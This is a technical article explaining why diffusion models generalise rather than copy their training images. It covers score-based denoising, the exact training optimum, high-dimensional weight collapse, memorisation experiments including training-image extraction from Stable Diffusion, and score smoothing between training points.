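# Why diffusion models can estimate high-dimensional distributions from small datasets: inductive biases and interpolation

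## How diffusion models estimate a distribution, and why the exact solution copies the training set

A diffusion model generates images, video, sound or molecular structures by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. During training, a neural network repeatedly receives training examples with random noise added, and the training procedure adjusts the network to bring its output closer to the clean example. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the approach in 2015, and Ho and colleagues made it practical for images in 2020.

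The training objective has an exact solution, but a model that reached it would only generate copies of its training examples. Networks trained on large enough datasets generate good new images, so something in the network, the data or the training must keep them away from the exact solution and close to a useful substitute. To judge the explanations for this, we need to know what a diffusion model estimates and how hard we should expect that task to be.

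### Estimating a distribution from examples

Suppose the training examples come from a fixed probability distribution p(x), such as the distribution of photographs of faces. Each example x is a list of d numbers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Density estimation is the task of estimating the unknown p from n examples, and a generative model draws new examples from that estimate.

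Estimating a distribution is easy in one dimension. We can divide the line into ten bins and count the examples in each, and a thousand examples give about a hundred per bin on average. With ten bins per dimension, there are 100 cells in two dimensions and 10^d cells in d dimensions. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes 10^3,072 cells, and any real dataset leaves essentially all of them empty. This is called the curse of dimensionality.

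Methods more sophisticated than counting also need far more examples as the dimension grows. Diffusion models work with the slope of the log-density, and *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a survey by Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), reports a result of Wibisono and colleagues on how well this slope can be estimated. For a broad class of smooth distributions in d dimensions, the best possible squared error from n examples shrinks only as n^(−2/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many examples in one dimension and about 10^463 times as many at d = 3,072.

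That figure describes the worst case. It rules out a method that does well on every smooth distribution, but not one that does well on photographs and badly on other things. Such a method needs an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. The network's architecture, the optimiser or the length of training can supply one. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, found that roughly 100,000 images were enough for their networks, and they infer that the networks' biases must be strong and well matched to photographs. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) lists smoothness, linearity, low dimensionality, denoising patterns adapted to image geometry,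 early training and the architecture itself among the biases researchers have proposed.

### Noise, denoising and the score

A diffusion model approaches p through blurred versions of it. Take a clean example x and add noise of strength σ:

y = x + σz,

where z is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The noisy examples y have their own distribution, p_σ. When σ is large, p_σ is almost a plain Gaussian, and every trace of the data has drowned. As σ falls to zero, p_σ turns back into p.

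The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, ∇ log p_σ(y). It is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which noisy examples become more probable most quickly. It has a simple relation to denoising, which follows from Bayes' rule. For one fixed clean example x, the density of y is a Gaussian bell centred on x, and the gradient of its logarithm is (x − y)/σ², an arrow from y toward x. The density p_σ mixes one such bell for every possible x. The gradient of the logarithm of the mixture is the average of the arrows, each weighted by the probability that its x was the source of y. Averaging gives

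∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²,

where E[x | y] is the mean of all the clean examples that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each is. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace the identity to the statisticians Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961).

The identity turns a problem about densities into a problem about removing noise. The denoiser D(y, σ) is a function that estimates the clean example from the noisy one, and its training minimises the average squared error

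L(D, σ) = E ‖D(x + σz, σ) − x‖².

For any D, this error splits into two parts. The first is the average of ‖x − E[x | y]‖², which no denoiser can remove because y does not contain enough information to recover x exactly. The second is the average of ‖E[x | y] − D(y, σ)‖², which is zero only when D equals the conditional mean. So the best denoiser is E[x | y], and (D(y, σ) − y)/σ² is then exactly the score. At high noise the best output looks blurred, because many different faces could have produced the same y and the output that minimises squared error is their average.

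### From a denoiser to new examples

To generate an example, a sampler draws y from a Gaussian of very large σ and lowers the noise step by step. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, reduce the deterministic version of this procedure to one equation:

dy/dσ = (y − D(y, σ)) / σ.

The denoiser's estimate of the remaining noise is y − D. A small step from σ to σ′ replaces y with D + (σ′/σ)(y − D), which keeps the estimated clean example and shrinks the estimated noise in proportion to the noise level. The sampler then calls the denoiser again at the new level, and D changes a little. The early steps determine the coarse layout, and the later steps add the detail. Karras and colleagues start at σ = 80, for pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and need 35 calls to the network to generate one image like those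 in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

If D is the true conditional mean at every noise level, y follows p_σ at each of those levels, and the final output follows p. Other samplers add a little fresh noise at each step and pass through the same distributions.

An imperfect denoiser produces an imperfect distribution, and the damage has a known limit. Let MSE(D, σ) be the denoising error of D on fresh examples from p, and let D* be the best possible denoiser. Then

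KL(p ‖ p_D) ≤ ∫ [MSE(D, σ) − MSE(D*, σ)] σ⁻³ dσ,

with the integral running over all noise levels. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution p_D lies from the true one, and it is zero only when the two agree. On the right stands the excess denoising error, summed over noise levels with a weight that grows steeply as the noise falls. The same excess error counts a thousand times more at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that learning the density is equivalent to denoising optimally at every noise level.

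The bound applies only to samplers that add fresh noise. For the deterministic equation above, a small average error in the score is not enough to give the same guarantee. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a counterexample by Li and colleagues, as well as theorems that restore the guarantee when the derivatives of the learned score are also accurate.

### The networks that do the denoising

In practice D is a neural network with millions of parameters. Most experiments on this subject use a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again through a mirrored series, with direct links between blocks of equal resolution.

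The blocks of a U-Net consist mainly of convolutions. A convolution computes each output pixel from a small window of input pixels and applies the same weights at every position. This gives it two properties, which Kamb and Ganguli (2025) define formally in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of input pixels. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input image shifts the output in the same way. But stacking layers widens the window, which reaches 92 by 92 pixels in the U-Net that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used for 80 by 80 images, and the usual practice of padding the image border with zeros breaks exact equivariance.

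An attention layer computes each output position as a weighted sum over all positions in the image, with weights that depend on the content, so it is not local. Many U-Nets include a few attention layers. Diffusion transformers, which many large image and video generators now use, replace the U-Net with a network that cuts the image into small tiles and processes them mainly with attention.

### The exact training optimum

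The denoising loss is an average over p, but p is unknown, so training averages over n examples x₁, …, x_n instead. The resulting minimization problem can be solved by hand, and Karras and colleagues give the steps.

Fix a noise level σ and a noisy input y. Each training example could have produced y, with a probability proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²). The part of the loss that concerns this particular y is therefore

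Σ_i exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) ‖D − x_i‖².

If nothing restricts the form of D, the output at each y can take whatever value makes this sum smallest. The sum is a bowl-shaped function of D with a single lowest point, which one finds by setting its derivative to zero:

D(y, σ) = Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i = exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖y − x_j‖²/2σ²).

The denoiser that exactly minimizes the training loss outputs a weighted average of the training examples, with weights that sum to one and decrease with distance from the noisy input y. It would be the best possible denoiser if the n training examples were the only clean examples. Much of the literature calls the corresponding score the empirical score. At very high noise, the weights are nearly equal and the output is close to the mean of the dataset. At very low noise, nearly all the weight is on the closest training example.

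Put this D into the sampling equation and it becomes

dy/dσ = Σ_i w_i (y − x_i) / σ.

As σ falls, y moves toward every training example at once, and each example's pull is proportional to its weight. Kamb and Ganguli describe the feedback that follows. If y happens to lie a little closer to one example, that example has more weight and a stronger pull, which brings y closer still and raises the weight again. The falling noise sharpens the contest even if y stays where it is, since the logarithm of the ratio between two weights is

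ln(w₁/w₂) = (‖y − x₂‖² − ‖y − x₁‖²) / 2σ².

Suppose the two squared distances differ by 2. The closer example then has 2.7 times the weight of the other at σ = 1, 55 times at σ = 0.5, and almost nine million times at σ = 0.25. Once a single example x₁ has all the weight, the equation becomes dy/dσ = (y − x₁)/σ. Its solutions are the straight lines y = x₁ + σc, where c is a constant vector, and they reach x₁ when σ reaches zero.

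The sampler with the exact denoiser also has to copy the training set because it reverses the noising process exactly, and that process began at the training examples.

The same holds for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity along straight lines between noise and data. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux et al., 2025) gives its exact optimum, which weights the training examples in the same way, and cites a formal proof by Gao and Li that this optimum generates only training examples.

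This collapse can be observed without a network, because a computer can evaluate the weighted average directly. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) does so with 10,000 training images and marks the collapse at the first sampling step where one image's weight exceeds 0.95. The collapse comes earlier when sampling is conditional, which makes sense if the condition, such as a class label, reduces the number of candidate images.

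### Two training points

The smallest example has one dimension and two training points, −1 and +1. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, uses it as a starting point. The exact optimum is a ratio of Gaussians that simplifies to

D(y, σ) = tanh(y/σ²),

an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. For a noisy value of y = 0.5 it gives the following.

| Noise level σ | Weight on +1 | Output D |
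|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve steepens as the noise falls. At σ = 0.1, the output climbs from −0.96 to +0.96 while y moves only from −0.02 to +0.02, and as σ approaches 0, D becomes the sign of y. Near y = 0 the sampling equation is approximately dy/dσ = y(1 − 1/σ²)/σ. Lowering the noise therefore moves y toward 0 while σ is above 1 and away from 0 once σ is below 1, and the movement away gets faster as σ shrinks. Every run ends at +1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below.

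The exact solution therefore generates −1 half the time and +1 half the time, and never 0.3. This is correct if the true distribution consists of just those two values. If the two points were instead drawn from a continuous distribution over the interval between them, the exact solution misses every other value in the interval, and Chen notes that its Kullback–Leibler divergence from any smooth density on the interval is infinite. The training loss is the same function in both cases, so the preference for a filled interval must come from something other than the loss.

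### How early a noisy example identifies its source

With two training points on a line, the exact solution settles on one of them only when the noise has fallen to about the size of the gap between them. In thousands of dimensions, it does so far earlier in the denoising process. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) uses tools from statistical physics to calculate when this happens.

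Their argument compares volumes. Take data whose d coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. After noising, each coordinate has variance 1 + σ², and in high dimension the noisy examples almost always fall in a region whose volume is proportional to (1 + σ²)^(d/2). The noisy versions of one particular training example occupy a much smaller ball, whose volume is proportional to σ^d with the same constant. The region therefore has room for about (1 + 1/σ²)^(d/2) such balls. If n is far below that number, the balls around the training examples do not overlap, and a noisy example lies in only one of them. It identifies the training example it came from once

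(d/2) · ln(1 + 1/σ²) > ln n.

The left side is the information y carries about x, in nats, and the right side is the information needed to identify one of n items.

For small colour images, d = 3,072. At σ = 1, where noise and signal are equally strong, the left side is about 1,065, so a dataset would need about 10^462 examples to keep the exact solution from singling out one of them. At σ = 0.1, it would need about 10^3,079. Real datasets are far smaller. With n = 50,000, the inequality already holds at σ ≈ 12, when the noise is twelve times as strong as the signal. For two-dimensional data and the same n, it holds only below σ ≈ 0.0045. Two-dimensional illustrations of diffusion are therefore misleading, because the weights collapse near the end of sampling in two dimensions but near the start for images.

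The Gaussian calculation gives an upper bound, because independent Gaussian coordinates retain more information after Gaussian noise is added than any other data with the same average variance per coordinate. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a photograph carries less information than 3,072 independent numbers would. The real requirement is therefore smaller than 10^462. For data that are not Gaussian, Biroli and colleagues replace the left side of the inequality with one computed from the entropy of the noisy data. To test the resulting criterion, they trained large U-Nets on 2,000 ImageNet images at two resolutions and on 200 images from the LSUN collection of scenes, where d = 12,288. They kept the sets this small because a network trained on more images could no longer reproduce the sharp behaviour of the exact score. Two separate measurements of the moment when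 a sample becomes tied to one training image agreed with each other and with the prediction.

Measurements on larger datasets suggest that the weaker requirement for real images is still not met. Bertrand and colleagues drew 256 pairs of noise and CIFAR-10 training images, mixed each pair at every stage of the process, and compared the exact flow-matching velocity with the direction toward the image in the pair. The two were already nearly the same less than a fifth of the way (σ = 4) from noise to data. So with 50,000 training images, the weighted average effectively has one term while the input still looks like static to a person. When they varied the resolution of a second dataset, Imagenette, the switch became sharper as the dimension grew. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* discusses whether simple structure in real data might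 prevent the exact solution from failing, and cites extensive experiments in which it still fails on datasets of realistic dimension.

Above the threshold, the exact training optimum is close to the best denoiser for p, because the balls around the training examples overlap so heavily that the noisy training set and the noisy true distribution are nearly the same. Biroli and colleagues describe three stages in a sampling run with enough data. The sample first wanders, then settles into a broad class (pandas or seashores in one of their experiments), and only later converges to one training image. A good network can therefore match the exact solution at high noise, but it has to differ from it below the threshold, where the sampler determines everything that distinguishes one image of a panda from another.

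### What counts as success

Authors use the word "generalisation" for at least three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Generated examples are novel if they are not copies of training examples. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) count a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Producing copies or near-copies of training examples is called memorisation.

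Training-set independence means that models trained on different samples from one distribution learn nearly the same function. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation this way and test it by training two networks on non-overlapping sets of images. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) quantifies the same idea by measuring how much information a generated sample contains about the particular set its model was trained on.

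Fidelity means that the generated examples follow the true distribution p. The Kullback–Leibler bound concerns this property, which is the hardest to check because nobody knows p for photographs. Attractive images are weak evidence of fidelity, since a model could generate flawless faces but generate some kinds of face far too often. The usual score for image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, compares summary statistics of generated and real images. Bertrand and colleagues caution that a model trained on 1,000 images scored well on it, even against unseen test images, while copying its training set.

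A model can have novelty and training-set independence without producing realistic samples. For example, suppose we fit a single Gaussian to the mean and covariance of a large set of photographs. Its samples copy none of the photographs, and fits to different large sets agree closely, but the samples look like coloured smears.

"Interpolation" also has two meanings. In supervised learning, a model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly. In work on diffusion models, as in the title of Chen's paper, the word usually refers to generating points that lie between training points. The exact training optimum of a diffusion model interpolates only in the first sense, because it fits the training objective perfectly but generates nothing between the training points.

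## What trained models do as the training set grows

The exact minimizer of the training loss copies its training set, however large the set is. Trained networks copy small sets but stop copying as the set grows, and over the same range of sizes they begin to generate good new images. Any explanation of why they differ from the exact minimizer has to account for the set sizes at which this change happens and how complete it is.

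### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained the same 7.6-million-parameter U-Net architecture on training sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 photographs of faces. They took the photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, and shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels. Unlike most diffusion models, these networks did not receive the noise level as an input and had to infer it from the picture.

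A network trained on a single face image denoised that image very well. Its error on other faces was large and hardly changed with the noise level, as one would expect if it returned the same face for every input. As the training set grew, the error on training images rose and the error on unseen test images fell. At 1,000 images the test error had started to improve at low noise, and at 100,000 the two errors were practically equal at every noise level.

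Two networks can have the same average error and still make different mistakes, so the researchers added a stricter test. They removed near-duplicate faces, split the rest into two subsets with no images in common, and trained one network on each. Then they started both samplers from the same noise image. With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of faces from its own subset. With 1,000, the outputs resembled a training face with some regions distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the images in either subset.

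The match is not perfect even then. In one pair of sampling runs that the researchers followed step by step, the images diverged around the middle of denoising and ended as different faces. They connect this to the instabilities that Biroli and colleagues predicted, where a small difference between denoisers can change which of several outcomes a sample settles into.

The change from copying to agreement also appeared on photographs of bedrooms, where networks trained on 100 images assembled their outputs from patches of several training images, and with a plain convolutional network that has 700,000 parameters and keeps the image at full resolution throughout. For bedrooms of 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 training images each were enough for two such networks to generate nearly identical samples.

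The amount of training data needed grows more slowly with image size than the curse of dimensionality would suggest. The researchers varied the width of the images from 20 to 160 pixels and enlarged the U-Net to match, from 360,000 parameters to 31 million. Larger images needed more training data to close the gap between training and test error, but going from 80 to 160 pixels increased the number of images needed by far less than going from 40 to 80 did. They suggest that fine detail takes less data to learn once the coarse content of an image is given.

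### What the agreement establishes

Let D_S be the denoiser that results from training on a set S, let D̄ be its average over all possible training sets of the same size, and let D* be the best possible denoiser. The average excess error splits into two parts:

E‖D_S − D*‖² = E‖D̄ − D*‖² + E‖D_S − D̄‖².

The part containing D* is the bias, the error that remains whichever training sample is drawn. The variance measures how much the result depends on the sample. If S and S′ are independent training sets, the average of ‖D_S − D_S′‖² is twice the variance. Comparing two networks trained on separate images therefore estimates the variance without requiring D*, but it gives no information about the bias. A denoiser that ignored its training data would have zero variance, however large its bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that good-looking samples do not guarantee a low bias.

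The result is arguably unsurprising, because two networks that are both good at denoising faces must resemble each other. If each has an average excess error of ε, the average squared distance between them is at most 4ε. The agreement also does not show that the networks work the same way internally, since both might rely on rough rules such as averaging neighbouring pixels and favouring a face in the middle of the picture.

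The objection is right about mechanism, which needs a separate analysis of what the networks learned. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because it leaves unexplained why both networks are close to D*. A method that had to work for every smooth distribution could not get close to D* from 100,000 examples in thousands of dimensions. Something restricts the learned function so strongly that the particular sample hardly matters. But both networks had the same architecture and training procedure, so the experiment cannot show whether the restriction comes from the data or the network.

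### Agreement across architectures

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. These included convolutional U-Nets and a transformer, models trained from scratch and one trained to imitate another model, and different schedules for adding noise. The researchers gave each pair of models the same starting noise and used a deterministic sampler. They counted two outputs as matching if SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, gave them a similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair matched on about 70% of 10,000 starting noises.

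All seven models saw the same images, so this experiment does not test whether models trained on different images would agree. Their agreement could also come from copying. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on very small sets agree because they all approximate the exact optimum of the training objective. Agreement breaks down as the set grows, and returns once the set is large enough for the models to generate new images. The function the models share at that size differs from the one they share on small sets, and only the small-set function has a known formula.

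The researchers found no comparable agreement among generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders, two older kinds of generative model, but it does not follow, as they infer, that these models capture the data distribution poorly. In a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, the score at every noise level determines which image each starting noise becomes, so two models with the same score must produce the same image from the same starting noise. Adversarial networks have no such constraint, so two of them could learn the same distribution while assigning its images to different starting noises.

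Zhang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn the true distribution, and they support this with data whose distribution they knew. On a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians, the learned score approached the true score as the number of examples grew. They also treated one trained diffusion model as the truth, generated a training set from it, and trained a second model on that set. The two models produced matching outputs for 80% of starting noises. This is direct evidence of fidelity to the true distribution, but the case is favourable because diffusion networks are known to be able to represent a distribution that one of them generated.

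The researchers also used the models to fill in missing parts of images, which requires a modified sampler. U-Nets still agreed with each other, as did transformers, but agreement between the two families dropped notably. The researchers conjecture that the modified sampler gives the networks inputs unlike those used in training, so the architecture would have more influence on the output.

### How researchers measure copying

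For small images, the usual test for memorization is the one-third rule, which counts a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) takes the rule from Yoon and colleagues, who chose the fraction because it matched human judgement.

A fixed distance threshold is a simpler way to detect copied training images, but it works badly. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried a strict threshold on CIFAR-10 and found that nearly every image it flagged was a blue sky or a green landscape. Plain images lie close to many others without copying any of them. One genuine copy was further from its source than a blue sky was from its nearest neighbour. They therefore compared each generated image's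 distance to the nearest training image with its average distance to the 50 nearest.

The one-third rule misses slightly imperfect copies of a training image that occurs twice, because each copy has two equally near neighbours. Pixel distances also miss an object copied into a new setting, such as a sofa from a training photograph that reappears in another room. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) defined copying to include such cases. It compared images using neural network features, and one of its measures matches the features piece by piece, so a single shared object is enough for a match. Such measures catch more copies, but the threshold is a matter of judgement.

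The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, cannot detect copying at all. It passes generated and real images through an image classifier and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A model that returned random training images would almost exactly match the mean and covariance that FID compares, and so would get a very low (good) score. Gu and colleagues confirm that FID is close to its best value when a model copies much of its training set. FID can also improve while a model becomes more dependent on its training data. Nasr and colleagues used a model's denoising error to predict whether an image had been in its training set. As training continued and FID improved, the share of training images they correctly identified rose from 7% to nearly 100%, with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

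### What moves the change from copying to novelty

*Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2023) proposed that diffusion models cannot both copy their training data and generalise. This would make them unlike image classifiers, which can fit every training label and still do well on new images. Gu and colleagues note that a classifier with under 25 million parameters can almost memorise the labels of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, while a diffusion model with about 56 million did not memorise the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Memorising an image takes far more information than memorising an ImageNet label, which is one of a thousand and so carries at most ten bits.

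Gu and colleagues trained EDM, the model design of Karras and colleagues, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how often it copied training images. On all 50,000 images, none of 10,000 generated images was a copy at any point in training. Copies remained rare at 20,000 and 10,000 images and became noticeable at 5,000. When they trained ten times longer than usual on 1,000 images, more than 90% of samples were copies. They then changed one factor at a time and looked for the largest training set at which at least 90% of samples were still copies.

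| Setting | Largest set that the model still copies |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 32×32 pixels | about 1,000 |
| Images reduced to 16×16 | just over 4,000 |
| Images reduced to 8×8 | about 8,000 |
| Network 2.5 times as wide (219 million parameters) | about 5,000 |
| Network six times as deep (138 million parameters) | 1,000 to 2,000 |

A trained network of fixed size copies its training images less as resolution increases, even though the exact optimum singles out one training image earlier in sampling in higher dimensions. The exact optimum switches sharply between thousands of training images, and a network of fixed size has more difficulty representing this function when each image has 3,072 numbers than when each has 192. Copying therefore depends on whether the network can reach the exact optimum during training. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that larger images need more data before training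 and test errors meet. This is compatible with the first result because they enlarged the network along with the image.

How often a model copies its training images depends on details of the network as well as its size. Of two U-Net variants trained on the same 1,000 images, one copied in more than 90% of its samples and the other in about 45%. Strong weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, cut the copying rate at 1,000 images from 92% to 14%.

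Conditioning has a larger effect because the exact optimum for a given label averages only over the training images with that label. Gu and colleagues gave 5,000 images random labels from a list of 1,000, or about five images per label. The share of samples that were copies rose from around 10% to over 90%, even though the labels held no information about the images. When they gave every image in CIFAR-10 its own label, so that the exact optimum for each label was to reproduce a single image, over 65% of the samples were copies, compared with none without labels.

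*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) shows the same dependence when the condition is a degraded version of the picture, in this case a 32-by-32-pixel face with added noise. The narrowest U-Net trained on 8,192 faces copied in 99% of cases when the condition was slightly noisy and in 18% when it was very noisy. With 32,768 faces, these figures fell to 52% and zero. On the smaller set, doubling the width brought back copying at every noise level.

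The boundary between generating new images and copying training images also depends on training time, with longer training leading to more copying. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) notes that it is hard to find one setup in which a model first produces reasonable images and later copies its training data within a practical amount of training. Models trained on very small sets copy without producing good new images, and models given standard training on large sets never start copying.

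### Copies from large models

Somepalli and colleagues trained models on 300 and 3,000 faces and compared them with a publicly released model trained on the full set of 30,000. Most samples from the model trained on 300 faces were extremely close to training images. With 3,000 faces, exact copies were rare. With 30,000, generated faces were on average no closer to the training images than those images were to one another. They also found no copies in a model trained on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that a large training set always prevents copying.

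Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model trained on billions of captioned web images, did copy some of its training data. The same researchers prompted version 1.4 with the captions of 9,000 training images and searched 12 million training images for matches to its outputs. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, the level above which the researchers saw substantial copying. Often the model had reused an object or a background and changed the rest. Since the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, the true rate was probably higher.

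To find near-exact copies of training images, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from each. Different starting noises should give different pictures, so they suspected a copy if at least ten of the 500 were almost identical. They extracted 94 images by a distance rule and 109 in total after checking candidates by eye. Most of the copied images had appeared at least 100 times in the training set. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images they targeted. It also reproduced three images that occurred only once, which the researchers had chosen for being unlike the rest of the data. The same approach failed on Stable Diffusion for the 10,000 most unusual images.

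Nasr and colleagues generated about a million samples from each of two publicly released diffusion models trained on all of CIFAR-10, and found 232 and 301 distinct copies of training images, or roughly one for every 3,500 to 4,500 samples. A test on 10,000 samples could easily miss copying at that rate, so this result is compatible with the zero copying rate that Gu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. A model can generate new images almost all the time and still reproduce particular training images, so the idea that copying and generalising exclude each other applies only to a model's output as a whole.

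Duplication largely explains which training images a model reproduces. An image that appears 100 times in the training set has 100 times the weight in the exact optimum's average, and the network is trained on it 100 times as often. Somepalli and colleagues found that training images with very close matches among the outputs appeared 34.1 times on average, against 11.6 for a random training image. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites earlier work reporting that nearly a third of the two billion images used to train the first Stable Diffusion were near-duplicates.

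Duplication explains only part of the copying, since small models trained on small sets copy images even when every image is unique. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of training images they could extract fell only from 1,280 to 986. Somepalli and colleagues add that repeating every image 1,000 times should change nothing if the number of training steps stays the same, so the effect of duplication depends on how often an image appears relative to the others. They suspect that duplicates, captions and long training together cause the copying in Stable Diffusion.

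These extractions are now old, but the copies have persisted in later versions of the same model. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether generated images match the training image behind their caption more closely than chance would allow, using 300 control captions to estimate chance. The test certifies 35 of 61 candidate images as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 32 of these are among the 36 certified for version 1.4. A simpler test that treats the generated images as independent would have certified 49. Realistic Vision 5.1, a model adapted from Stable Diffusion 1.5, inherited most of the same copies.

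That test used base models from 2022, so it does not measure the copying rate of image generators from 2025 and 2026. Closed systems are also harder to examine, because nobody outside the company can compare their output with the full training set.

### Overfitting that falls short of copying

A model that produces no copies may still treat its training images differently from others. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured this through the denoising error. At each noise level σ they computed

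G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ),

where L_train is the error on training images and L_val the error on validation images that the model never saw. They used EDM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and its successor EDM2 on ImageNet. The gap grew with training time and model size, and it was larger for smaller datasets. With long enough training, the error on unseen images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling.

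The performance gap between seen and unseen images is concentrated at intermediate noise. At very high noise, the best guess is close to the average of the whole dataset, which works equally well for seen and unseen images. At very low noise, the input already shows nearly all of the image. At intermediate noise, the exact optimum starts to favour individual training images, so a network that approaches it does better on images it has seen.

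Kaiser and Kollmann reproduced this pattern in two dimensions, with training and validation points alternating around a circle. They imitated an imperfect network by blurring the training points with Gaussian noise of strength δ, which turns the exact optimum D₀ into

D_δ(y, σ) = (δ² y + σ² D₀(y, √(σ² + δ²))) / (σ² + δ²).

This is the exact optimum when δ = 0. A larger δ makes the denoiser behave as if the noise were higher than it is, and it also passes part of the noisy input straight through. The gap shrank as δ grew, and also when the points lay closer together on the circle.

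The effect also appears during sampling. Kaiser and Kollmann took partly denoised samples, had the model predict the clean image from each, and compared the predictions with the 20 most similar training and validation images of the same class. With longer training and larger models, the predictions became more similar to the training images relative to the validation images, but no less similar to the validation images in absolute terms. They also cite Garnier-Brun and colleagues, who found that samples can drift towards the training data while the error on unseen images is still falling.

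This limits how far one can generalize from the equal training and test errors that Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured. Their U-Net had 76 parameters per training image when trained on 100,000 faces. EDM has over a thousand per image on CIFAR-10, and its training and test errors clearly differ, even though Gu and colleagues found no copies in its output. A network can therefore pass every test for copying while its denoiser still depends measurably on which images it was trained on.

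## The view that smoothing fills the gaps between training points

The denoiser that exactly minimizes the training loss copies training examples because, at low noise, its output jumps abruptly from one example to another. Neural networks tend to learn gradual changes earlier and more easily than abrupt ones, which is called spectral bias. The most direct explanation of how diffusion models generate samples that aren't in the training set is that spectral bias leads the network to learn a smoothed version of this denoiser, with which a sample can stop between two training examples.

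The training loss does little to prevent this. It averages the error over noisy versions of the training examples, which lie close to the examples when the noise is low. If the training points are −1 and +1 and σ = 0.1, the midpoint is ten standard deviations from both, so the network is almost never trained there. Its inductive bias therefore determines its output in the gap.

### Two training points and a smoothed denoiser

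For training points at −1 and +1, the exact optimum is D = tanh(y/σ²). Chen replaces it at low noise with three straight pieces:

D(y, σ) = y/(1 − κσ) where |y| is below 1 − κσ, and D = ±1, the sign of y, outside that range.

A smaller value of the constant κ makes the function smoother. Averaging the sign of y over a window that extends 1 − κσ to either side gives the same function. At σ = 0.2 and κ = 1, its slope at y = 0 is 1.25, compared with 25 for the exact optimum.

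Within the middle range, the sampling equation dy/dσ = (y − D)/σ becomes

dy/dσ = −κy/(1 − κσ),

and its solutions are y = c(1 − κσ) with c constant. The denoiser's output along such a path is always c, so its estimate of the clean example never changes, and the sample moves in a straight line to c. A sample at 0.4 when σ = 0.2 has c = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and stops there. With the exact denoiser it would end at 1.

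| Position at σ = 0.2 | End with the exact denoiser | End with the smoothed denoiser, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the sampler uses the exact denoiser down to σ = 0.2 and the smoothed one from there. At the switch, a sample near +1 is at 1 + 0.2z, where z is standard Gaussian. If z is below −1, which happens about 16% of the time, the sample lies in the middle range and ends between the training points. The other 84% of samples are still copies. The share that ends between the training points is about 31% at κ = 0.5 and 2% at κ = 2.

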